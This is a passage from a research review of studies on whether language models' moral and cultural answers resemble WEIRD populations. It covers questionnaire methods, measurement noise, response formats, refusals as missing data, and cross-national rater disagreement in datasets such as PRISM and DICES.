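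This result contradicts the surveys less directly than it seems to. Jin and colleagues changed the language of the question and the human comparison group together, so they did not test whose moral judgments a model's answers resemble when the question is in English. Matching a language to a country is also imprecise, since people in many countries speak English or Spanish. And if people nearly everywhere would rather save five lives than one, a model can match them without having learned anything about their culture.

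The models' answers changed with the language of the question, but the changes did not follow culture. Grouping languages by Llama 3.1 70B's answers put English with Finnish and Chinese, and Hungarian with Kazakh and Uyghur. The Moral Machine's clusters, by contrast, separate English-speaking countries from East Asian ones. Llama also gave more weight to animals' lives when asked in Georgian, Filipino or Maltese. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) also found that models' preferences varied with the language and sometimes differed sharply from people's.

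### Moral questionnaires

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the 36 moral foundations statements to ten American models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, and ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They compared the models' ratings with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people. They standardized each respondent's ratings so that only the relative importance of the statements counted, then calculated a similarity score from −1 to 1.

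All 20 models were more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, by an average of 0.175. This gap did not detectably differ between models from Chinese and American companies. On 19 ethical questions from the World Values Survey, the gap was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 narrower for the Chinese models than for the American ones. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

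Some of the gap on the moral questionnaire comes from the human data, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. A lean towards Americans is therefore not always a sign of American values, but every model leaned further towards the Americans than the Chinese average did.

Care accounts for about a third of the gap. The models and the Americans rated it above every other foundation, while the Chinese participants gave it only middling ratings. Haslett and colleagues note that companies train models to be harmless, and that avoiding harm is the counterpart of care. Raters in Shanghai and Ohio who follow an instruction to reward harmless answers would push a model in the same direction. Chinese companies presumably also recruit more of their raters in China than American companies do, so the raters' nationality alone is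 a poor explanation for the models' similar results.

American raters may have influenced the Chinese models indirectly. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, which would have passed on whatever those models had learned from their raters. Haslett and colleagues also point to the large share of English in web text. They could not separate these causes because the companies do not disclose their training data.

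Giving the questionnaire in Chinese, or telling the model that it was from China, moved the similarity scores in the expected direction, but by less than 0.02 each. Other studies have found larger effects of language. Haslett and colleagues report that Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral rated care, loyalty and purity higher in Western languages such as French than in Chinese or Japanese. They consider the purity difference to be in the wrong direction, because low purity ratings are part of the Western pattern. But in the data from Atari, Haidt and colleagues, the Japanese average for purity (2.63) is lower than the French one (3.09), so the difference between French and Japanese may not be so strange. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested six languages with the older version of the questionnaire and found fairly high care scores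 in most of them, while scores for the other foundations varied more.

Researchers have also asked models to predict people's moral values. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of these values in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and especially poor for the Middle East. An earlier version, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, reports that GPT models overestimated how much people value care and underestimated how much they value purity.

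On the cultural map, by contrast, the models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed Iran more accurately than any other country. This may be because newer models contain more information, or because their training data included the map's published results but no comparable results on purity.

### From forced choices to ordinary advice

A forced dilemma would give a woman with a job offer abroad and a sick mother two options, to go or to stay. In a conversation, a chatbot can suggest that she ask for a later start date or find out what her mother wants. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference such alternatives make, using 307 dilemmas. About half were adapted from film plots, and the rest involved decisions an AI system might face. People and 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged the dilemmas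 with two options and with four. The added options were a compromise between the original two and an action that changed the terms of the problem.

When given four options, people chose an alternative to the original two about 61% of the time. Models chose an alternative 41% of the time when people had written the alternatives and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. The comparison isn't exact because the two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, but people chose from both sets at nearly the same rate. Models may therefore favour options that read like their own answers, which a test with two fixed options could not show.

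The extra options also changed which values the models appeared to hold. Choi and colleagues had a Claude model label the values behind each choice. In the film dilemmas, the share of choices labelled as expressing freedom fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in the seven models they report in detail, but by less than 1 point among people. On those dilemmas, the models looked more attached to freedom, relative to people, when they had only two options than when they could compromise. The study did not compare people from different countries, so it can't show whether the models' choices became less WEIRD.

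A related weakness of questionnaires is that a model's answers may not match its advice. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that economists distinguish the preferences people state from the ones their choices reveal, which often differ, and predicts a similar gap in models trained on human writing. A model that gives care the highest rating on a questionnaire might still advise the woman to take the job. Her own messages can also affect the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) notes that research on advice has mostly studied one-way answers, so it offers little evidence about how a model responds once a user has made her wishes clear.

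Some researchers now use dilemmas that people have actually asked about. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) takes its dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit. These are much closer to ordinary use of a model than dilemmas about a car with failed brakes. But Reddit users' answers are a poor human baseline for a model's, because the users are another self-selected group and it is normal on these forums to argue with the person who asked.

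## How reliable the tests are

Most of the evidence that language models resemble WEIRD populations comes from questionnaires written for people. Psychologists call a test reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers who give such tests to models have seldom checked their reliability or validity. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 earlier tests of models' values and found reliability statistics for only three.

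### The Inglehart-Welzel map

Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models on a cultural map developed by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map reduces answers to ten survey questions to two coordinates. Five questions mainly determine where a population falls between survival and self-expression values: how happy people are, whether they trust others, whether they would sign a petition, how justifiable they find homosexuality, and whether they rank order and stable prices above free speech and a say in government. The other five, about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn, mainly determine where it falls between traditional and secular values.

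To draw the map, researchers put the national averages on a common scale and find the two directions along which countries differ most. They then apply the same calculation to a model's answers. Daryani and colleagues instead gave the components of each axis equal weight, so distances on their map are not comparable with those on Tao and colleagues' map. The map has held up well for human populations. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that independent studies have recovered similar dimensions over time. But the axes summarize which answers tend to occur together among people, and a model's answers may not follow the same pattern.

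### Noise in the positions

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how far a model moves on this map because of wording or chance alone. Of the twelve models they tested, six were American, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four were Chinese (Yi-6B and three sizes of Qwen2.5), and one, Mistral-7B, was French. Saudi and Chinese developers trained the last, AceGPT-7B, for Arabic. The map used the 88 countries with data on all ten questions.

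Each model answered every question under 30 different instructions, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The neutral tone just introduced the question, the friendly one invited honest thoughts, and the one Nguyen and Ahmad call combative demanded a direct answer. The researchers also repeated one instruction ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that start off a model's random choices between words. For each model and question they then calculated

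noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across instructions) / spread between models

When asked to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable abortion is, Yi-6B gave answers with a standard deviation of 1.48 across seeds and 1.37 across instructions, for a total of 2.85. The average answers of the eleven models that answered this question had a standard deviation of 1.46. Dividing 2.85 by 1.46 gives a ratio of 1.95. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than answers typically differ between models.

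The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers, or 42%, and exceeded 2 in 14 of them. Bigger models were not always steadier. The ratio exceeded 1 for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions, for GPT-4o-mini on two, and for the small Qwen2.5-3B on none. Adding the two kinds of noise is strict, and the more usual method, taking the square root of the summed squares, would put fewer pairs above 1. Claude's ratios, however, are too low because the researchers could not vary its seed.

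Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o had been from the average country when Tao and colleagues tested it. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11 units. Repeating the test without a change of tone still placed GPT-4o about 0.45 units from the reference position that Nguyen and Ahmad took from the earlier study. Since GPT-4o had been only 0.20 units from Finland, the test is not precise enough to establish that Finland was its nearest neighbour.

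Rewording a survey question for convenience can also affect the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often refused the survey's own question, which asks how important God is. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

### Refusals as missing data

Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 instructions, and AceGPT never answered the question about national pride. Neither model could be placed on the map, because that requires answers to all ten questions.

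The gaps left by refusals would be a problem even if there were few of them, because they are not random. Developers train models to be careful with contested subjects, and attitudes to homosexuality and abortion are among the answers that best separate WEIRD countries from others. Dropping the refused questions therefore removes much of the difference researchers want to measure, while dropping the models that refuse leaves results that describe only the more compliant ones. Qi and colleagues tested an old model partly to avoid refusals, which limits what their results can show about its successors. Counting a refusal as a middling answer is no better. When Nguyen and Ahmad did this for AceGPT, as an illustration they do not endorse, the model's answers came out closest to those of countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe.

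### What the noise leaves standing

All ten models that had a position, including all four Chinese ones, fell in the self-expressive half of the map. Their average was within 0.39 units of the reference position from Tao and colleagues.

The noise-to-signal ratio does not count against this result, because it measures signal as the spread between models, not the distance between models and people. If all twelve models rated the justifiability of homosexuality between 9 and 10, the spread would be so small that a half-point variation in their answers would push the ratio above 1, yet every model would still be far from opinion in Pakistan. This is close to what happened, since GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B gave homosexuality the highest possible rating every time they answered. A high ratio is a good reason to distrust a ranking of models from most to least WEIRD, but it can't show that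 a lean they all share is noise.

Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the models' shared lean towards self-expression comes less from their training text than from the test, which consists of ten questions asked in English. They point out that Qwen's developers trained it heavily on Chinese text and that AceGPT's Arabic training did not bring it near any Arab country. Neither example is strong evidence, because AceGPT has no valid position and a model trained on a lot of Chinese may also have been trained on a lot of English. People in Jordan and Sweden answer the same ten questions very differently, so the questions themselves do not lead every respondent towards self-expression. Asking in English might have that effect on a model if it makes the model express the views of people who write in English. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that they could not test this because they asked every question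 in English.

### Formats, extrapolation and steering

Claims about WEIRD models are better judged against the differences between human populations. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made this comparison in *Randomness, Not Representation*, testing five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 poll questions from Durmus and colleagues' GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

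Part of this problem is easy to fix. Models often favour an option because of its label or position, and Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 92% of the time. Researchers can cancel out much of that bias by presenting every question in both orders and averaging the results. Those who used only one order may have mistaken the bias for one of the model's values.

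Khan and colleagues also had the models choose between job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The models' preference between those two styles depended on whether they played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions tested, though not on individualism.

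Those six dimensions come from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who used them to compare national cultures. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries using all six dimensions, then using fewer. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance, both for real national scores and for models playing people from those countries. A model that resembles Swedes on religion may therefore not resemble them on work or authority, and a test that covers a few subjects can't establish that the model resembles Swedes overall.

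When the researchers tried to steer models by telling them to answer as people from 15 countries, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the national averages as those averages were from each other. A better prompt that included sample answers cut this ratio to 1.94. However, national averages lie close together near the middle of the scale, while a model usually picks one option. A real Nigerian who strongly agreed with a statement would also be far from the Nigerian average. Newer models did much better when Daryani and colleagues asked them to estimate whole populations' answers, so the poor results were partly due to the method.

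Khan and colleagues showed that the response format can change a test's result. Another team had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of 11 countries when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. It may still have a preference, because a trained reluctance to rank people would produce the same answers. But users who never force a choice may never see the ranking. The Moral Machine dilemmas also lack a neutral option, so their results carry the same uncertainty.

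### Forced choices and free answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined forced choice with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". People can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but can't stay neutral. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave models the quiz had pressed them to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the options without this pressure, even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. Most of the responses that didn't pick an option gave arguments for both sides.

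The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B write freely, for example in a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, a model that had mostly agreed when choosing from a list of answers now mostly disagreed. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement, which suggests that the list encourages agreement. Among the propositions that changed on the quiz's social scale, 85% of GPT-3.5's and 69% of Mistral-7B's moved in the libertarian direction. If value surveys have the same flaw, they could understate how individualist a model's ordinary writing is.

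Small changes of wording, such as asking for its "view" instead of its "thoughts", also led GPT-3.5 to contradict itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. But as with the map, the general direction was much steadier than the exact position, and both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

### Models that match no population

Some researchers reject the comparison with human groups altogether. In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers to opinion polls are strongly biased and vary little on each topic, but that the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. On this view, a model has no social position, WEIRD or otherwise, and a critic who finds one is mistaking random variation for a pattern.

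An earlier study, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), suggests how the accident could happen. The researchers gave 43 models questions from an American census survey. When they randomized the order of the options, the models' answers approached an even split, as random guessing would produce. A model that answers this way will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. In a value survey, that could easily be a WEIRD country, since nearly everyone in some religious countries gives the same answer about God or homosexuality. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a related pattern, in which models playing people from different countries gave answers near the middle of almost every scale.

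Guessing cannot explain why a model gives homosexuality the top rating every time. Across 262 survey variables, Atari and colleagues also found a strong link between a country's wealth and its similarity to GPT. A bias that varied purely at random between topics would not easily produce that link. But Boelaert and colleagues are right that a model can resemble a population on average without answering like its members.

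People's answers to different survey questions are often correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models many times and measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated. The study also covered six human populations, including Iran and the United States. The models' patterns of correlation differed more from the American pattern than any two of the human patterns differed from each other. The model whose average answers were closest to people's, a version of Mistral, had one of the less human patterns.

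The result for that Mistral model also depends heavily on how researchers collect its answers. When Libovický had the model reason first and sampled many answers, its average squared difference from American opinion was 0.022, about the gap between two Western countries. When he took only its single most likely answer, the difference was 0.188, larger than the gap between Americans and Iranians. Several well-known studies, including Tao and colleagues' study, used the single most likely answer.

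The unusual patterns among the models' answers fit the earlier findings that GPT was an outlier on some dimensions and that many newer models lie outside the human range.

### Other languages

Asking the same questions in another language can show whether the lean comes only from using English. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in English and in Chinese. Switching to Chinese reduced the models' total distance from China by 15%, but overall they remained closer to the United States. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States in every condition, even when asked in Chinese and told to answer as Chinese people. However, GPT-4.1 matched China well in Chinese, and GPT-4 was closer to China even in English.

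The exact distances are not very reliable. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes that, according to the survey's manual, scores can be compared only between samples matched on everything except nationality, and new scores cannot be compared with the published ones. Comparing the same model in two languages avoids some of this problem, and that comparison showed a modest change.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) examined which position models treated as neutral on 14 political topics in 16 languages. That position shifted with the language, but in different directions on different topics, and it did not detectably follow the values of the language's speakers. With only 16 languages, the study could have missed a weak relationship. Durmus et al. and Wedgwood et al. also found that changing the language did little to bring a model closer to that language's speakers. Asking questions in English therefore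 does not fully explain the lean, although nearly all this evidence comes from questionnaires.

### Open-ended advice

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas. In one, which is almost the same as the case of the woman with the job offer, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents who need support. The questions came from users in ten countries, in English or the local language, with or without a sentence naming the country. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

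American users who asked in English got advice that scored 4.23 on average, where scores above 3 are individualist and scores below 3 are collectivist. In other countries, the average was 3.94 when users asked in the local language and 3.74 when they also named their country. The advice was more collectivist in these cases, but the average stayed above 3 everywhere except India, where answers in Hindi to users who named their country averaged 2.93. Among users who named their country, asking in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice about 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist.

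The paper's headline result is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, with the largest gap in Nigeria and a reversal in Japan. This result rests on a much weaker comparison, between a judge's score for a piece of advice and a survey average rescaled to run from 1 to 5. A 3 may not mean the same thing on both scales. The survey questions also seem to be the wrong ones. Jeripity Venkata uses question 75 of the World Values Survey's latest wave to measure attitudes to women's careers and question 71 to measure deference to authority, but those questions are about confidence in universities and in the government, respectively.

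The scores that two models gave the advice agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). Both models were told which country each user came from, and they may share the lean they were judging. Several of the dilemmas also reveal what the user wants. In one, a woman whose husband expects her to stop working writes that she doesn't want to give up her career, so a model that sides with the user will sound individualist. The study is reasonable evidence that three current models often favour personal choice in conversation, but it does not measure how much their advice differs from what people in Lagos or Delhi would give.

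A model's questionnaire answers may not predict the advice it gives. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of open models in which the values a model expressed in a questionnaire had almost no correlation (0.04) with those it expressed in free-text responses to everyday situations.

### What a sound test would need

A sound test would use real user requests and let the model answer at length. People from each country would judge the answers without knowing which model or prompt produced them, and would also say what advice they would have given. Their advice would provide a human standard in the same form as the model's answers, unlike a survey average.

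Researchers who still use questionnaires could take the wording from the World Values Survey's own translations. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) counts more than 50 of these for the latest wave. Each question should appear in several wordings and in both orders, with a neutral option. Libovický recommends dozens of sampled answers for each. Researchers should report refusals question by question and check which country a simulated respondent answering at random appears to resemble. Khan and colleagues also want researchers to publish their plans in advance, so that they can't pick a format afterwards to get the conclusion they want.

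Asking more questions also makes the tests more reliable. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models with scenarios in which both options were defensible, 11 of them in Russian as well as English. Scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale as roles and topics changed, but the models stayed in much the same order. A test designed to rank models can therefore do so reliably, although the ranking does not show how close any model is to people.

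No earlier study meets all these conditions, but some findings need less precision than others. The broad finding that models' survey answers are closer to those of WEIRD populations holds across many models, question sets and wordings, and in the few other languages researchers have tried. The finding that models' answers are also more uniform than any population's is about as well supported. By contrast, the country nearest to a given model, the ranking of five models by how WEIRD they are, and the ranking of the acronym's five letters all depend on differences that a change of format could reverse. Tao and colleagues' suggestion that human feedback made GPT-3.5 more secular has the same weakness, because it rests on how far one model's answers moved between versions, and a change of tone can move a model's answers just as far.

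## Studies of whether raters from different populations disagree

A skewed rater pool changes a model only if the people missing from the pool would have judged the answers differently. The job-offer example assumed a gap of 50 points between the two groups. To measure the actual gap, researchers have asked people from different countries and social groups to rate chatbot answers or other short texts, and recorded who gave each rating.

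### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people at the end of 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. About 300 came from Britain and about 300 from the United States, in samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The rest came from 33 smaller national studies. Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in 38.

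Most of them then had six conversations with chatbots: two on any topic, two on something related to their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, participants had no guidelines on what made an answer good.

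The researchers ranked the models again using ratings from one region at a time. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. One version of Meta's Llama fell seven places in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. A company choosing a model based on these ratings could therefore have chosen differently depending on which region's ratings it used.

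Some of this movement in the rankings is probably due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly, and the 1,246 people in the ranking analysis averaged fewer than 180 per region. Participants also wrote their own messages, so people in different regions were not rating the same answers. Rankings also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr did well on controversial topics and badly in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

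The team also simulated letting a group of people pick one model for everybody. Americans as a whole tended to like the model less when 100 American men chose it than when a representative group of 100 did. When 100 white Americans chose, the population's average satisfaction was slightly higher than with the representative group, but non-white Americans were worse off. Even the most popular model, when shown alongside three other models picked at random, had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite, compared with 25% for a randomly picked model.

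### Offensiveness and safety across countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment, so the regions can be compared directly on the same material.

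Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the region around China to 1.19 in Arab countries, with the bottom of the scale counted as 0. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain, but the largest gap, 0.39 points, is only about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual ratings. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them. A company's guidelines would probably have the same effect.

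Davani and colleagues also tested whether the differences followed the WEIRD pattern. People in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to find the comments less offensive, but the relationship was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded China, where ratings were unusually low. Even then, the predicted gap between the United States and Egypt, the country furthest from it on Muthukrishna and colleagues' scale, was only about 0.36 points.

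Participants then filled in the moral foundations questionnaire so that the researchers could test whether moral values account for the regional differences. Care and purity accounted for a small part of them. Within a country, somebody who scored one point above the national average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the figure was 0.05. A country's average score on either foundation had no significant effect. But the estimate for a country's average care score (0.27) was larger than the one for individuals, and 21 countries are too few to measure such an effect precisely. The study therefore shows that moral values help explain disagreement within countries, but leaves open how much they explain differences between them.

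For chatbots, the main source is a pair of Google datasets presented in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). Both contain conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the first, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the second, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations. Such projects normally collect three to five ratings per conversation, which is too few to compare groups.

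Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed the Indian and American ratings as well as the offensiveness data. They searched more than a thousand candidate studies for safety ratings that included raters' demographics and countries, and found eight datasets. They sorted raters into the four quarters of the Inglehart-Welzel map and looked for items that most people in exactly one quarter would probably call unsafe. In most datasets, about 10% of items met this criterion. One was a comment calling the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asking how long it would take to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries marked it as offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

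The 10% figure depends on the threshold. It drops to about 3% if the researchers require more certainty, and some of these disagreements would arise by chance, since a group may have as few as three votes. Most of the disagreements also run in the same direction. In the DICES data, Indian raters alone would have judged 107 conversations unsafe and American raters alone 23, which suggests that the Indian raters mostly applied a stricter standard. A company that wants to filter out unsafe answers needs to know about that standard. It matters less in preference data, because a rater who finds both answers somewhat worse than other people do may still pick the same one.

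In the second DICES dataset, the majority judgment of American raters differed from that of Google's safety experts on 34% of conversations. Usually the experts called the conversation unsafe and the raters called it safe. In the first dataset, Indian and American majorities disagreed on about 13% of conversations. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the conversations were different, but the people who write a company's guidelines may disagree with its raters more than raters in two distant countries disagree with each other.

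### Variance between groups and between individuals

In the offensiveness study, stable differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9%, and region for 0.7%. Knowing a person's country would therefore have helped very little in predicting how offensive they would find a comment.

Other studies have also found that raters' backgrounds explain only a limited part of their disagreement. Across their eight datasets, Saakyan and colleagues found that a rater's cultural zone, a finer grouping than the quarters of the map, accounted for about 5% of the variance between raters on average. Age, gender and ethnicity together also accounted for about 5%. Culture accounted for 18% in a dataset about stereotypes in images, but raters from each culture judged a different set of images, which may have caused some of the effect. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure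 Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of eight datasets in which observable traits, including location, income and education, explained only a limited part of raters' disagreement.

Raters from the same region may not agree with each other more than with outsiders. *GRASP* (2023) tested the offensiveness data for such cohesion and found no significant sign of it among raters from the Indian cultural sphere or from the region around China.

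These percentages are easy to misread in two ways. First, as with cultural distance, a small figure can reflect a sizeable disagreement. Country and region together account for 3.6% of the variance. If a difference between two equally large groups accounted for that much of the variance on an evenly split yes-or-no question, the groups would be 19 percentage points apart. In the job-offer example, a gap of that size would put the pool's preference off by 12 points instead of 32.5, still enough to change the majority on a close question.

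Second, the figures describe how high or low people's ratings are overall. A harsh rater and a lenient one give very different scores on a five-point scale, yet they may choose the same answer every time they compare two. The same is true of raters from a country that scores harshly on average and raters from one that scores leniently. For preference data, the useful figure would be how often groups rank the same two answers in a different order, which the variance in average harshness does not measure.

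Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, came closer to measuring this by bringing back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries after two years. They had trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another that also learned a separate profile for each participant. In blind conversations, people preferred both versions to the original model, but the personalized version did only marginally better than the pooled one. The experiment can't show whether this is because people mostly reward the same things in a chatbot or because half a dozen conversations are too few to learn what makes one person different. It does show that ratings from a very mixed group were consistent enough to produce a model most of them liked better.

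### Age, politics and ethnicity

The largest comparison of groups within countries is HUMAINE, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). Its 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States each sent every message to two unnamed models at the same time. After at least three exchanges, they chose the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. The study covered 28 models, and the researchers weighted the results to match the two countries' censuses.

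Age divided people more than politics or ethnicity did. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55, and in Britain it went from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of one or two places may mean little, but the difference between age and the other traits is large. The comparison did not include education or income, two of the traits in the WEIRD acronym.

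*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that younger raters in the DICES data were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, whatever their other traits. Race and ethnicity mattered only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm. For example, South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

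Age was the strongest source of disagreement that HUMAINE measured. It is not part of the WEIRD acronym, but the early rater pools at OpenAI and Anthropic also underrepresented older people. A company that balanced its pool by country but kept hiring people in their twenties would still have missed the disagreement between age groups.

### Style and values

Raters can disagree about style, such as whether short answers are better than long ones, or about values, such as whether a daughter should stay with her sick mother. Only disagreement about values is directly relevant to the claim that models have a WEIRD outlook, and most of what raters reward seems to be style.

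Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, tried to list everything people look for in an answer. They took 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models, and had GPT-4o suggest why each voter preferred the winning answer. This produced 4,469 differently worded reasons, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. Clarity was a reason in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and concision in 15%. When 50 people judged a sample of the votes, they picked "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time.

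The study didn't record who the voters were, so it cannot compare populations or establish that people everywhere want the same few things, as its results seem to suggest. It also used only English conversations, many of them about technology, and GPT-4o guessed the voters' reasons. Even if every guess was right, people with the same reasons can prefer different answers. For example, a Dane and an Egyptian could each choose the advice about the sick mother that seemed "clearer", yet choose opposite advice.

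PRISM is better evidence because participants talked about their values and about controversies. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of its ratings, comparing only answers to the same message. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, even though the PRISM team had told the models to stay under about 50 words to keep length from affecting the ratings. Lists and headings raised the score by 1.9 points, and refusal or disclaimer phrases lowered it by 2.1. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, an answer's similarity to what they had written about their own values made no difference. This similarity is a crude measure of shared values because it only compares wording and subject.

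Participants did not seem to care much whether a chatbot reflected their values. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, the lowest of the seven qualities Chen and colleagues examined, compared with 90 for helpfulness. Ratings for values also varied the most. In about a fifth of unguided conversations, participants marked values as not applicable to their choice. Knowing more about a participant improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11 points.

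But style and values overlap. One user can see a refusal to say whether abortion is wrong as a matter of style, while another sees it as a moral failing, and some people may like long answers because they cover more points of view. In HUMAINE, participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues point out that either the models had become similar on these qualities or ordinary conversations rarely tested them. Nearly three quarters of the conversations were requests for information. So the evidence that raters mostly reward style comes largely from conversations in which they had little else to judge.

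### Similar answers hide disagreement

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, so similar answers hide disagreements between raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." If the model writes only secular answers, the ratings can't show that some people would have preferred an answer that draws on the user's faith.

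Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore wrote the alternatives themselves. They prepared 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. Each had three answers, one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them, plus an ordinary answer from Llama. Most sets varied along the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The polling company YouGov then showed 20 of the requests, in local languages, to each of about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

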